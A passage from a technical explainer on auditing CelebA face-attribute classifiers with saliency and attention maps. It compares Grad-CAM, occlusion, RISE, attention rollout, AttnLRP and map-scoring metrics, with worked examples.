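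The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for "young" is more puzzling. If a network averages its feature maps, the gradient is the same in every cell, so the two methods should give identical saliency maps at that layer. Draelos and Carin name ResNets as an example. The gap therefore implies that the saliency maps did not come from the feature maps directly before a plain average, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a difference in the quality of the methods. In the notes to their code, they say they converted the networks from another software framework and "slightly adapted" them. This may have changed the final layers, or the saliency maps may come from a slightly earlier point in the network.

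This matters for the conclusion about the bias because the network may have used the eyes more than its Grad-CAM maps show. For faces predicted to have no eyeglasses, Grad-CAM put 0.1 percent of the map on the eye blocks on average, while HiResCAM put 20 percent there.

An auditor can run two quick checks on an ordinary ResNet. The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps should agree, and if the network has a single final layer, the average of the signed CAM cells plus the bias should equal the logit. If either check fails, the program is probably using the wrong layer.

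### Maps without gradients

Another approach is to make an occlusion map. The auditor slides a grey square across the photograph, runs the classifier at each position, and records how far the logit moves away from the predicted answer (down for a "yes", up for a "no"). In the hat example, if covering a cell reduced its features to zero, covering the top of the head would raise the logit from −1 to 0, so that region supported the "no". Covering the collar would lower the logit to −1.5, so the collar opposed the "no".

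This method works on any classifier, and it tests the whole network instead of only the last layers. It can also be used to detect when an answer depends on the bias, because covering any part of the face then makes little difference. However, it requires many runs. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions on a 224-pixel photograph, although each run gives the logits for all forty attributes.

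Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM by how closely its maps matched occlusion maps. Across 2,510 photographs of everyday objects, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.254, where 1 would mean that they ranked the regions identically. Grad-CAM matched occlusion better than the existing methods they compared it with, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but the agreement was still weak.

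One square at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either earring is enough for a "yes", covering one of them changes little. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, deals with this by hiding many places at once. It draws a small random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, and lays it over the photograph. After several thousand runs with different masks, the value at pixel $x$ is

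$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n\,p} \sum_{m=1}^{n} y_m \, M_m(x)$$

where $n$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the average share of the picture left visible, $M_m(x)$ is 1 where mask $m$ leaves the pixel visible and 0 where it hides it, and $y_m$ is the classifier's probability for the original answer. The value is roughly the average probability over the runs in which that pixel was visible. For a "no" answer, $y_m$ is one minus the probability of "yes". The map is random, so the auditor should repeat it with new masks to see how much it changes.

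Both methods show the classifier pictures unlike any in its training data. A grey square over the mouth might change the logit because the classifier responds to it as it would to a beard or a microphone. Some methods combine the two approaches. Ablation-CAM switches off feature maps and measures the drop in the output, while Score-CAM uses the feature maps to alter the photograph, according to the guide to the software that Zhang and colleagues used (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021, *Introduction: Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*). Zhang and colleagues had not yet found a way to extend their correction for "no" answers to Score-CAM.

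### Layer, resolution and normalisation

For ResNet-50, Gildenblat and contributors recommend the output of the final block, and Serianni and colleagues also use the final layer. An earlier layer's 14 by 14 grid would separate the lips from the chin better, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much less specific to one category in earlier layers. An auditor can recognise this problem when the maps for unrelated attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", look nearly the same on one face. The software can also average the maps from several layers, but the signed cells would no longer add up to the logit.

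Enlarging the map adds no detail, although the smooth result can look precise, and it spreads some of the weight into neighboring blocks. If all of a map's weight is in one cell away from the edge, bilinear enlargement leaves only about 56 percent of it inside that cell's 32-pixel block, so a perfectly placed map would score 0.56 against a mask of that block. Zhang and colleagues enlarge the map to fit the mask, whereas Serianni and colleagues avoid this loss by shrinking the mask to fit the map. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable, especially for small regions.

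Normalisation determines how bright each map looks. Draelos and Carin scale each map to run from 0 to 1. A photograph with almost no evidence then gets a map as bright as one with strong evidence, and tiny random differences can fill the whole range. Scattered bright spots on faces with very low raw values are a sign of this. Serianni and colleagues divide each map by its total so that every face counts equally in an average, because otherwise the faces with the largest raw values dominate. A blank map can't be divided this way because its total is zero, so the auditor needs a rule for blank maps and should report how many there were.

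The software by Gildenblat and contributors offers two optional kinds of smoothing to make maps look nicer and fit better around objects. Smoothing makes a map more plausible but not more faithful, so an audit should leave it off. If the user doesn't specify an output, the program maps the one with the highest score. For a face classifier, that could be "no beard" on one photograph and "young" on the next, regardless of which attribute the auditor meant to study. When this happens, the maps meant for lipstick and "male" are identical for each photograph.

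## Reading attention weights inside the model

Some networks compute attention weights while making a prediction, and an auditor can save these instead of estimating a map from outside the model. The saved weights accurately record numbers the network used, but a region can have a high weight and still have little effect on the prediction.

### One spatial attention map per attribute

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, built a convolutional network of this kind and trained it on CelebA. The earlier layers of a ResNet form a feature extractor, which turns the photograph into feature maps. An attention branch uses these to compute a separate 14 by 14 attention map for each of the forty attributes, so the map for "smiling" can differ from the map for "eyeglasses". The later ResNet layers form a perception branch, which predicts each attribute in turn from the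 features weighted by that attribute's attention map.

The weighting takes one of two forms. If $g_c(i,j)$ is the value of feature map $c$ in a cell and $M(i,j)$ is the attention weight there, the perception branch receives either

$$g'_c(i,j) = M(i,j)\, g_c(i,j) \qquad \text{or} \qquad g'_c(i,j) = (1 + M(i,j))\, g_c(i,j)$$

In the first form, which multiplies a cell's features by its attention weight, a weight of zero removes the features. In the second, which multiplies them by one plus the weight, a weight of zero leaves them unchanged and a weight of one doubles them. Fukui and colleagues use the second form by default for classifying objects, because it gave fewer errors at four of the five network sizes they compared, but their formula for face attributes is the first. An auditor should check the code to see which form a network uses, because the same map means different things under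 each.

The attention branch also makes its own predictions. It averages each attribute's map over the cells and converts the average into a probability, and training penalises errors in this prediction as well as in the final answer. This pushes each map towards places with evidence for its attribute. The map therefore works like a class activation map for the attention branch's answer, but the final answer comes from the perception branch, whose layers may use the same features differently. The attention branch can predict "no" only if the map's average is low, so the map may show little of the evidence against the attribute.

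On CelebA, the network's average accuracy was 91.07 percent, compared with 90.69 percent for an ordinary ResNet-101, and it did better on 27 of the 40 attributes. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Weighting the features seems to have helped slightly, but that doesn't show whether the maps explain the network's answers. To assess this, Fukui and colleagues relied on example maps, which highlighted the mouth, eyes, beard and hair for the matching attributes. The examples show that the maps are plausible but don't test whether they are faithful.

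Kimura and Tanaka (2019), in *Interpretation of Feature Space using Multi-Channel Attentional Sub-Networks*, gave every attribute a separate attention map for each of 128 feature maps. The maps for "mouth slightly open" covered only the mouth, while those for "smiling" covered the mouth and eyes, which they considered consistent with human instinct. They penalised large attention weights during training, which makes the maps look selective. But because they used the $(1+M)$ form, a cell with a weight near zero still passes on its features almost unchanged.

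Comparing attention maps across attributes may be more useful for an audit. The map for "heavy makeup" correlated most with the map for "wearing lipstick", followed by the one for "male". The network may use some of the same features to detect makeup and classify gender, but a correlation between maps can't show whether it uses one as a shortcut for the other.

### Weights and contributions

A simplified network shows how far attention weights can differ from contributions. In this network, the later layers only add up what they receive, and a cell's contribution is the amount it would add to the logit without weighting. The table shows what each of four cells adds to the logit under the two forms.

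| Cell | Attention weight | Contribution | Added under $M \cdot g$ | Added under $(1+M) \cdot g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 | −5.7 |

Under $(1+M) \cdot g$, cell B has one ninth of cell A's weight but adds almost three times as much to the logit. Cell C would be completely dark on the map, but it also adds more than cell A. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, attention multiplies features by a factor between 1 and 2, so it can at most double one cell's influence relative to another's. The features themselves can differ by much more.

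The first form comes closer to what people expect from an attention map, because a dark cell adds nothing. But a brighter cell can still add less than a darker one. If cell B's contribution were 10 instead of 5, it would add 1.0 and overtake cell A. The weights also have no sign, so cells A and D look equally bright although one supports "yes" and the other "no".

In a real network, the later layers do more than add up the weighted features, so a cell's contribution isn't fixed. An auditor can estimate it for a given prediction by applying Grad-CAM or HiResCAM to the features after the attention weighting. If the result looks very different from the attention map, the map is a poor guide to what drove the prediction.

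Even an exact contribution applies only to a cell, and a cell can depend on a large area of the photograph, called the cell's receptive field. In the original ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 pixels wide, and the pooling step after it widens the field to 11. The next three stages contain 3, 4 and 6 three-by-three filters. Each filter widens the field by 8 pixels in the first of these stages, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. A cell in the 14 by 14 grid therefore has a receptive field 11 + 24 + 64 + 192 = 291 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel photograph.

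Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually influence it most, because more routes through the filters connect them to the cell. But a feature in the mouth cell can also carry information about the eyes, for example if it responds to a smile only when the skin around the eyes is creased. A map that peaks on the mouth would then correctly show that the mouth cell had the most weight, but not that the eyes contributed to its features. An auditor can test for this by covering the eyes and checking whether the features in the mouth cell change.

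### Queries, keys and values

In a vision transformer, this mixing of information is the main operation. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole photograph. A typical classifier makes its predictions from the class token alone.

In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the attention weight, and the value is the content that the network passes on. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, self-attention is

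$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each row of $A$ therefore shows how one token's update divides among all the tokens. The simplest attention map takes the class token's row from the last layer and arranges its 196 patch weights in a 14 by 14 grid.

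The attention map leaves out the value vectors. If $a_i$ is the weight on patch $i$, $v_i$ is the patch's value vector and $w$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the class token's update, the patch contributes about $a_i (v_i \cdot w)$ to the logit. A patch with a weight of 0.05 can therefore contribute more than one with a weight of 0.3. If $v_i \cdot w$ is 8 for the first patch and zero for the second, their contributions are 0.4 and zero.

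*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) builds maps from this product and keeps the negative values. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" showed the reverse. Such a map would suit yes-or-no attributes because it shows the evidence for both answers. But Su and Luo first soften the network's attention weights, so their maps do not use the exact weights behind the prediction. The amount of softening they recommend matched object outlines best, but a softer setting scored higher when they tested faithfulness by removing patches.

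Each layer also runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. A common shortcut is to average the weights over the heads. If one head gives the mouth a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.45, even if later layers don't use the first head's output.

A residual connection adds the output of self-attention to the existing token, so a patch can keep most of its content whatever the attention weights are. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately, and the attention weights don't capture that step. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that an attention map explains only the softmax output and leaves out the rest of the model.

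The tokens also mix information as they pass through the layers. A convolutional network's receptive fields grow gradually, but self-attention connects the whole image from the earliest layers (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025, *There is More to Attention*). By the last layer, the mouth patch's token may hold information from the eyes, the hair and the background. A high weight on the mouth patch means only that the class token took in a lot of the information in that patch's token, whatever part of the image it came from.

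### Tracing attention back to the photograph

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow this mixing back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer and assumes that half of every updated token comes from self-attention and half from the token's previous content. If $W_l$ holds the averaged weights of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each token to itself, then

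$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Consider a transformer with two layers and three tokens: the class token, one patch over the eyes and one over the mouth. These are its attention weights, rounded:

| Token being updated | From class token | From eyes | From mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eyes, layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mouth, layer 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
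| Class token, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After the adjustment for residual connections, the first layer's matrix and the class token's row in the second layer are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{class row of } A_2 = (0.6,\; 0.1,\; 0.3)$$

and multiplying the row by the matrix gives (0.48, 0.28, 0.24).

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) expands this kind of product into a sum over paths. Three paths lead from the eyes to the final class token. The class token can take in the eyes patch in layer 1 and keep that content in layer 2 (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). It can take in the eyes patch in layer 2 (0.1 × 1 = 0.10). Or it can take in the mouth patch in layer 2, after that patch has taken in content from the eyes (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). The total is 0.28. The last layer alone puts three times as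 much weight on the mouth as on the eyes, but rollout ranks the eyes slightly higher because the mouth patch already contains information from them.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they compared attention in the last layer with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. In a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared attention with gradients instead, and both correlations were low, at 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. They caution that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. One is that every token is an equal mix of old and new content, regardless of how much self-attention changed it.

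A more basic problem is that, when a transformer predicts all forty face attributes from one class token, rollout gives the same map for every attribute of a given image. The attributes share the same attention weights. Only the final layer, which converts the class token into forty logits, treats them differently, and rollout doesn't use that layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) make the same point about object categories in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

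The maps for "wearing lipstick" and "male" would therefore be identical on every photograph, so every such network would fail the lipstick test, even one that detects lipstick perfectly. A transformer with a separate class token for each attribute could give separate rollout maps, but they still wouldn't show whether a region raises or lowers the attribute's score, and they would leave out the value vectors.

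Averaging across heads can also hide differences between them, so Ayyar and colleagues compute attention rollout for each head separately and keep only unusually high values, which makes the maps sparser and easier to look at. However, their method multiplies the weights of, for example, head 3 in one layer by those of head 3 in the next, as if information stayed within the same head across layers. Abnar and Zuidema note that the network mixes information from different heads between layers, and that an analysis of individual heads has to account for this.

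### Maps for one attribute

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make attention specific to one output by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial z}{\partial A} \odot A\right)$$

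where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. To combine the layers, the method starts with the identity matrix, $R = I$, and replaces $R$ with $R + \bar{A}R$ at each layer. The class token's row of the final $R$ is the map.

Suppose a head puts 0.6 on the mouth and 0.2 on the eyes. For "wearing lipstick", the gradients are 2 and 0.5, so the products are 1.2 and 0.1. For "male", the gradients are −1 and 3, so the products are 0 and 0.6 after negative values are set to zero. The same attention weights therefore produce a mouth map for one attribute and an eyes map for the other. The gradient also includes the value vectors, which the attention weights leave out, because the gradient with respect to the weight on patch $i$ equals $v_i \cdot w$. Multiplying it by the weight gives the patch's approximate contribution.

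Chefer and colleagues designed the method for models with one output per category. If a model has a single logit per attribute, "no" answers need the same correction as in Grad-CAM, which is to take the gradient of $|z|$. Achtibat and colleagues also object that a method that keeps only positive products can't take counteracting evidence into account.

Relevance propagation traces the prediction back through every operation in the network, including those outside self-attention. It treats the logit as the total relevance and divides it among each layer's inputs in turn, starting from the output. If a logit of 3 is the sum of 4 from one input and −1 from another, those inputs receive relevances of 4 and −1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the values on the final map relate directly to the size of the logit.

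Self-attention makes this division harder because it multiplies the attention weight by the value, and both depend on the photograph. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives each of them half the relevance of their product. It traces the value's half back to the patch that supplied the content, and the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and key. The map therefore also includes evidence about why the patch received attention, which rollout can't show because it doesn't trace how the weights were computed.

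For the softmax, AttnLRP uses the rule

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \left( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \right)$$

where $x_i$ is a score before the softmax and $s_i$ is the resulting weight. The subtraction accounts for the fact that raising one score lowers all the other weights. Some relevance disappears at this step. Even if all the scores are zero, the softmax still gives every token an equal weight, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias that absorbs part of the relevance. As with the bias of a ResNet, that part has no location in the photograph.

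The maps also depend on a setting, $\gamma$. Relevance maps from vision transformers tend to be noisy, and Achtibat and colleagues reduce the noise with a rule that favours positive contributions by an amount set by $\gamma$. They list the need to tune $\gamma$ as a limitation. The rule can matter more than how a method treats attention. Adding it to an older relevance method raised that method's faithfulness score on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP scored 6.19. In a face audit, the auditor should choose $\gamma$ on other photographs, before seeing the test maps.

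In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing relevance methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the numbers that encode each patch's location. Position could matter for faces, since a dark patch at the eyes may be evidence of eyeglasses, while one at the chin may be evidence of a beard.

### Bright spots on the background

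Attention maps from large vision transformers often show a few very bright patches on empty background, such as a plain wall beside the head. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied these patches in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled photographs that can serve as the starting point for a classifier. About 2.4 percent of the tokens had a norm (overall size) above 150, while most of the others were below 100. These outliers were mostly on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

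Darcet and colleagues then trained simple models to extract information from single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary token, but 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were more useful for recognising the type of aircraft in a photograph, with 79.1 percent accuracy compared with 17.1 percent for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

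In a face audit, high attention on a patch of wall could therefore be mistaken for a background shortcut when the patch's token holds information about the face. Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar when a ResNet's maps highlighted the corners of the picture.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one model to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the outliers and the attention peaks to any patches they chose, including a set in the shape of a heart. Moving the outliers into an extra token outside the image left accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 71.3 percent, whereas switching the neurons off reduced it by about 20 percent.

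The network evidently has to store this information somewhere, but it doesn't have to use that particular background patch. An attention peak there is therefore poor evidence that the patch supports the answer. An auditor can test this by covering the patch with another plain colour. If the logit hardly changes and the peak appears on a different patch, the network was probably using the first one for storage.

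As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots, although they used four in most of their experiments. Jiang and colleagues' extra token has a similar effect on an already trained network. It alters the network, so an auditor who uses it should confirm that the predictions for the test faces stay the same.

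In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found that they don't hold for every model. In a smaller DINOv2 model, one patch dominated the attention map without having an unusually large norm, so checking the norms would have missed it. Some small models of other types had outliers too. In Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, the high-norm tokens clustered in meaningful parts of the image, so an auditor who discarded them as storage could lose real evidence. Registers cleared the attention maps of DINOv2, the only model that Baxevanakis and colleagues had in a version trained with registers.

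It is less clear what registers contain. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, broke the tokens of two small DINOv2 models down into simpler features and switched off the five most active ones. In the register tokens, this reduced the similarity between the network's original and altered patch descriptions by 48.17 percent, compared with 0.31 percent in the outlier tokens of the model without registers. Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important.

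Two problems weaken the comparison. Switching off the five *least* active register features did almost as much damage, 47.05 percent, which suggests that the disruption itself mattered more than which features Varma and colleagues removed. They also defined outliers as the 2.37 percent of tokens with the largest norms, a group that exists in any model. Both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the small DINOv2 model has no true outliers, so the 0.31 percent may describe ordinary tokens.

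Registers also make an attention map less complete. The class token can take in information about the face from a register, but a register doesn't correspond to any location in the photograph, and the last layer's weights don't show which patches its content came from. An auditor who publishes a clean map from a network with registers should therefore report how much of the class token's attention went to them.

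## Scoring maps over many faces, and what audits of CelebA found

A map from Grad-CAM or a transformer's attention weights describes one photograph, while an audit makes a claim about a classifier, such as that it relies on the lips more for "wearing lipstick" than for "male". To support such a claim, the auditor has to turn each map into a number, combine the numbers over many faces, and know what number an uninformative map would get.

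### Why a few example maps are not enough

Sarridis and colleagues show six randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps from a gender classifier they had trained to depend on lipstick. The lips ranked first in the average over the test set, but the six maps don't highlight the mouth consistently, so someone who saw only these could miss the cue. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, found that occlusion maps from the same model also varied from face to face because of pose, lighting and objects in front of the face.

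Six maps that agree are not much better evidence than one. If 39 percent of a classifier's maps missed the mouth, all six maps would still highlight it in about one random sample out of twenty. Published examples are often not chosen at random, and a researcher who picks the clearest maps will tend to pick ones that match expectations. Looking through hundreds of maps by eye is also unreliable, because two people can form different impressions of the same set.

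### Three scores

Zhang and colleagues use proportional energy, the share of a map's weight that falls inside the expected-region mask. If $A(i,j)$ is the map's value in a cell and $B(i,j)$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B(i,j)\, A(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A(i,j)}$$

FaceX, the method of Sarridis and colleagues, uses the average activation per region. It first scales each map to values between 0 and 1. If $G$ is the scaled map, the score for a region is

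$$\text{IoR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B(i,j)\, G(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} B(i,j)}$$

The abbreviation stands for "intersection over region". FaceX computes this score for 19 regions, including skin, hair, each lip and earrings. It then averages each region's score over the test photographs and ranks the regions.

Attention-IoU, introduced by Serianni and colleagues, adapts a standard way of comparing two outlines, which divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The adapted version also works for maps with graded values. Each map is first divided by its total, giving $\hat{M}_1$ and $\hat{M}_2$, and then

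$$\text{A-IoU}(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_1(i,j)\, \hat{M}_2(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\hat{M}_1(i,j) + \hat{M}_2(i,j)}{2} \right)^2}$$

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no cells. In the mask score, $M_2$ is the mask of a facial feature, shrunk to the map's grid. In the heatmap score, $M_2$ is the same network's map for another attribute, such as "male", on the same photograph. The heatmap score needs no mask, so an auditor can use it for "young" or "attractive", which have no clear expected region.

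Suppose a map has four cells, (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), and the first two are the expected region. The proportional energy is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.40. For the FaceX score, dividing the map by its maximum gives (0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.5), and the first two values average 0.50. For Attention-IoU, dividing the mask by its total gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying the map by this mask cell by cell and adding the products gives 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The average of the map and this mask is (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and the squares of its values add up to 0.30. The score is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

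The table compares this map with three others.

| Map | Proportional energy | FaceX average | Attention-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Even: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All in one expected cell: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exactly on the mask: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some very different maps get the same value on each score. A map that covers only half the mask gets the maximum score for proportional energy. The FaceX average for one region excludes everything outside that region, so an even map also gets the maximum score. Attention-IoU is 0.80 both for the even map and for a map that lies entirely inside the mask. Reporting two of the scores can prevent most of these confusions.

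The score also depends on how the map is scaled. If the auditor subtracts the minimum before dividing, as some programs do, the FaceX score of the first map drops from 0.50 to 0.33, and the even map has no score because every value becomes zero divided by zero.

### What an uninformative map scores

The first map in the table is worse than an even map on all three scores, even though its Attention-IoU of 0.67 sounds like a good match. Audits therefore need to report every score beside the score of a map with no information.

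For proportional energy, the even map's score is simply the share of the picture that the mask covers. For Attention-IoU, if the mask covers a share $f$ of the cells, the even map scores

$$\frac{4f}{1 + 3f}$$

On a 7 by 7 grid, this gives 0.15 for a mouth that fills two cells and 0.64 for hair that fills fifteen. Serianni and colleagues call their metric size-invariant, meaning that the score stays the same when the map and the mask grow together, but this doesn't make mouth and hair scores comparable.

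An even map is also an easy baseline to beat, because saliency maps of faces tend to be bright in the middle whatever the network was trained to do. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that class activation maps on a 7 by 7 grid highlighted similar central regions even when the classifiers had learned to recognise the output of different image generators. John and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM mostly highlighted the centre of the face. A mask over the nose would score well on such maps for almost any attribute. A stricter baseline is the network's average map over all forty attributes, scored with the same mask.

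*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tests for chance agreement in another way. The method ranks image regions twice, by their importance to the model under test and by their importance to a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, such as gender. It then measures how well the two rankings agree after controlling for the ranking from a third, reference model. It shuffles the regions and repeats the calculation to estimate how much agreement chance would produce. This test may be too lenient on faces, because neighbouring regions share weight on a coarse map and shuffling separates them.

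### Averaging over faces

An auditor can score each face and average the scores, or average the maps and score the result. These two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the lipstick map is (1, 0) and the "male" map is (0, 1) on one photograph, and the two are reversed on another. The maps don't overlap on either photograph, so the average heatmap score is 0. But both average maps are (0.5, 0.5), so their score is 1. Serianni and colleagues score each face first, which avoids this problem.

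The auditor also has to decide what to do when a region is missing. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes relative aggregation, which skips images without the region, from absolute aggregation, which counts them as zero. If earrings appear in one photograph out of five and average 0.5 when they do, the relative score is 0.5 and the absolute score is 0.1. The relative score measures how much earrings matter when someone wears them, and the absolute score measures how much they matter across the dataset. FaceX uses the relative score. In CelebA, its average for earrings therefore comes mostly from women, while its average for lips comes from everyone, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from differences between the faces being averaged.

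Averaging the maps into one *picture* creates a further problem, because the mouth is not in the same place in every photograph. FaceX doesn't need to align the faces, since it draws the masks separately for each one. Zhang and colleagues use fixed masks and leave out turned heads. They measure how far the nose lies from a line joining the point midway between the eyes to the middle of the mouth, and drop the face if this distance is at least a tenth of the line's length.

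John and colleagues keep the photographs of turned heads and transfer their maps to a standard frontal face. They fit a three-dimensional face model to each photograph and to the standard face, so every point on one has a counterpart on the other. They cover a small patch around each point in the photograph, record how far the classifier's confidence drops, and add the drop at the matching point on the standard face. Some parts of the face have more points than others, so they divide each total by the number of patches that covered that place. Without this correction, the nose disappeared from the map because it had few points.

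To test whether the alignment helped, they also made average maps with no alignment and with a simpler alignment based on a few landmarks. They then darkened the parts of photographs where each map was bright. Darkening based on the fully aligned map hurt the classifier most on every measure. The method only covers points on the fitted face, so it would largely miss a classifier's reliance on long hair, a necklace or the background.

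*Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) describes a lighter method that places 89 points on each image, 68 of them on the face, joins them into triangles, and stretches each triangle to fit a standard face. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, standardised maps in a similar way before averaging them by expression and age group.

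The number of faces needed depends on the claim. For a face recognition model, John and colleagues could see the main pattern after 100 photographs, and adding more than 1,000 hardly changed the average. A claim about a subgroup needs enough photographs of that subgroup. The auditor can estimate the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement and recomputing the score.

This covers variation between photographs but not between networks. Two networks with the same design and training data can learn different cues because training involves randomness. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks and reported the spread of their scores. One network is enough when auditing a particular commercial classifier, but a claim about what networks learn from CelebA requires testing several.

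### Common answers and the bias term

Zhang and colleagues compared the two ResNet-50 networks described earlier, one trained on CelebA as it is and one trained with extra weight on rare labels. The table gives the average proportional energy of their Grad-CAM maps. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Attribute (common answer) | Unadjusted, common | Unadjusted, rare | Reweighted, common | Reweighted, rare |
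|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open (no, 52%) | 0.637 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Young (yes, 78%) | 0.330 | 0.962 | 0.734 | 0.900 |
| Bangs (no, 85%) | 0.013 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| Wearing necktie (no, 93%) | 0.002 | 0.805 | 0.215 | 0.791 |
| Double chin (no, 95%) | 0.001 | 0.187 | 0.045 | 0.254 |
| Bald (no, 98%) | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.431 | 0.687 |

In the unadjusted network, the energy for the common answer falls almost to zero when that answer is much more common than the other. Rarity seems to matter in its own right, because the difficulty of locating a "no" can't fully explain the difference. For "young", the common answer is "yes", and its energy is still lower than the energy for "no". Reweighting helps most attributes but does little for "double chin".

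An evenly spread map can't score 0.001, because it would score 0.02 even with a mask of a single block. Scores this low come from the blank maps and bright corners described earlier, since a blank map counts as zero and no mask includes a corner. The reweighted network's average maps show no activity in the corners.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the unadjusted network gets its common answers from the bias, and the training formula makes this plausible. The formula penalises the squared difference between the logit and a target of +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". With 2.3 percent of faces labelled "bald", the best constant logit for a network that ignored the photograph would be 0.023 − 0.977 = −0.954, close to the target for "no". If the bias supplies this value, the network has to use the image only to raise the logit for bald faces.

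Reweighting makes each bald face count about 42 times as much as each non-bald face. The two answers then have equal total weight, and the best constant output is zero, on the border between "yes" and "no". The network now needs evidence from the photograph for both answers, and its maps for "no" are no longer almost empty.

However, Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that features from the image don't influence these answers. The unadjusted network recognised 81 percent of the bald faces and called only 0.5 percent of the others bald, which it could not do without using the photograph. A network can raise the logit when the top of the head shows signs of baldness and leave it close to its constant value when there are none. The map for "no" would then be blank, even though the answer depends on that region.

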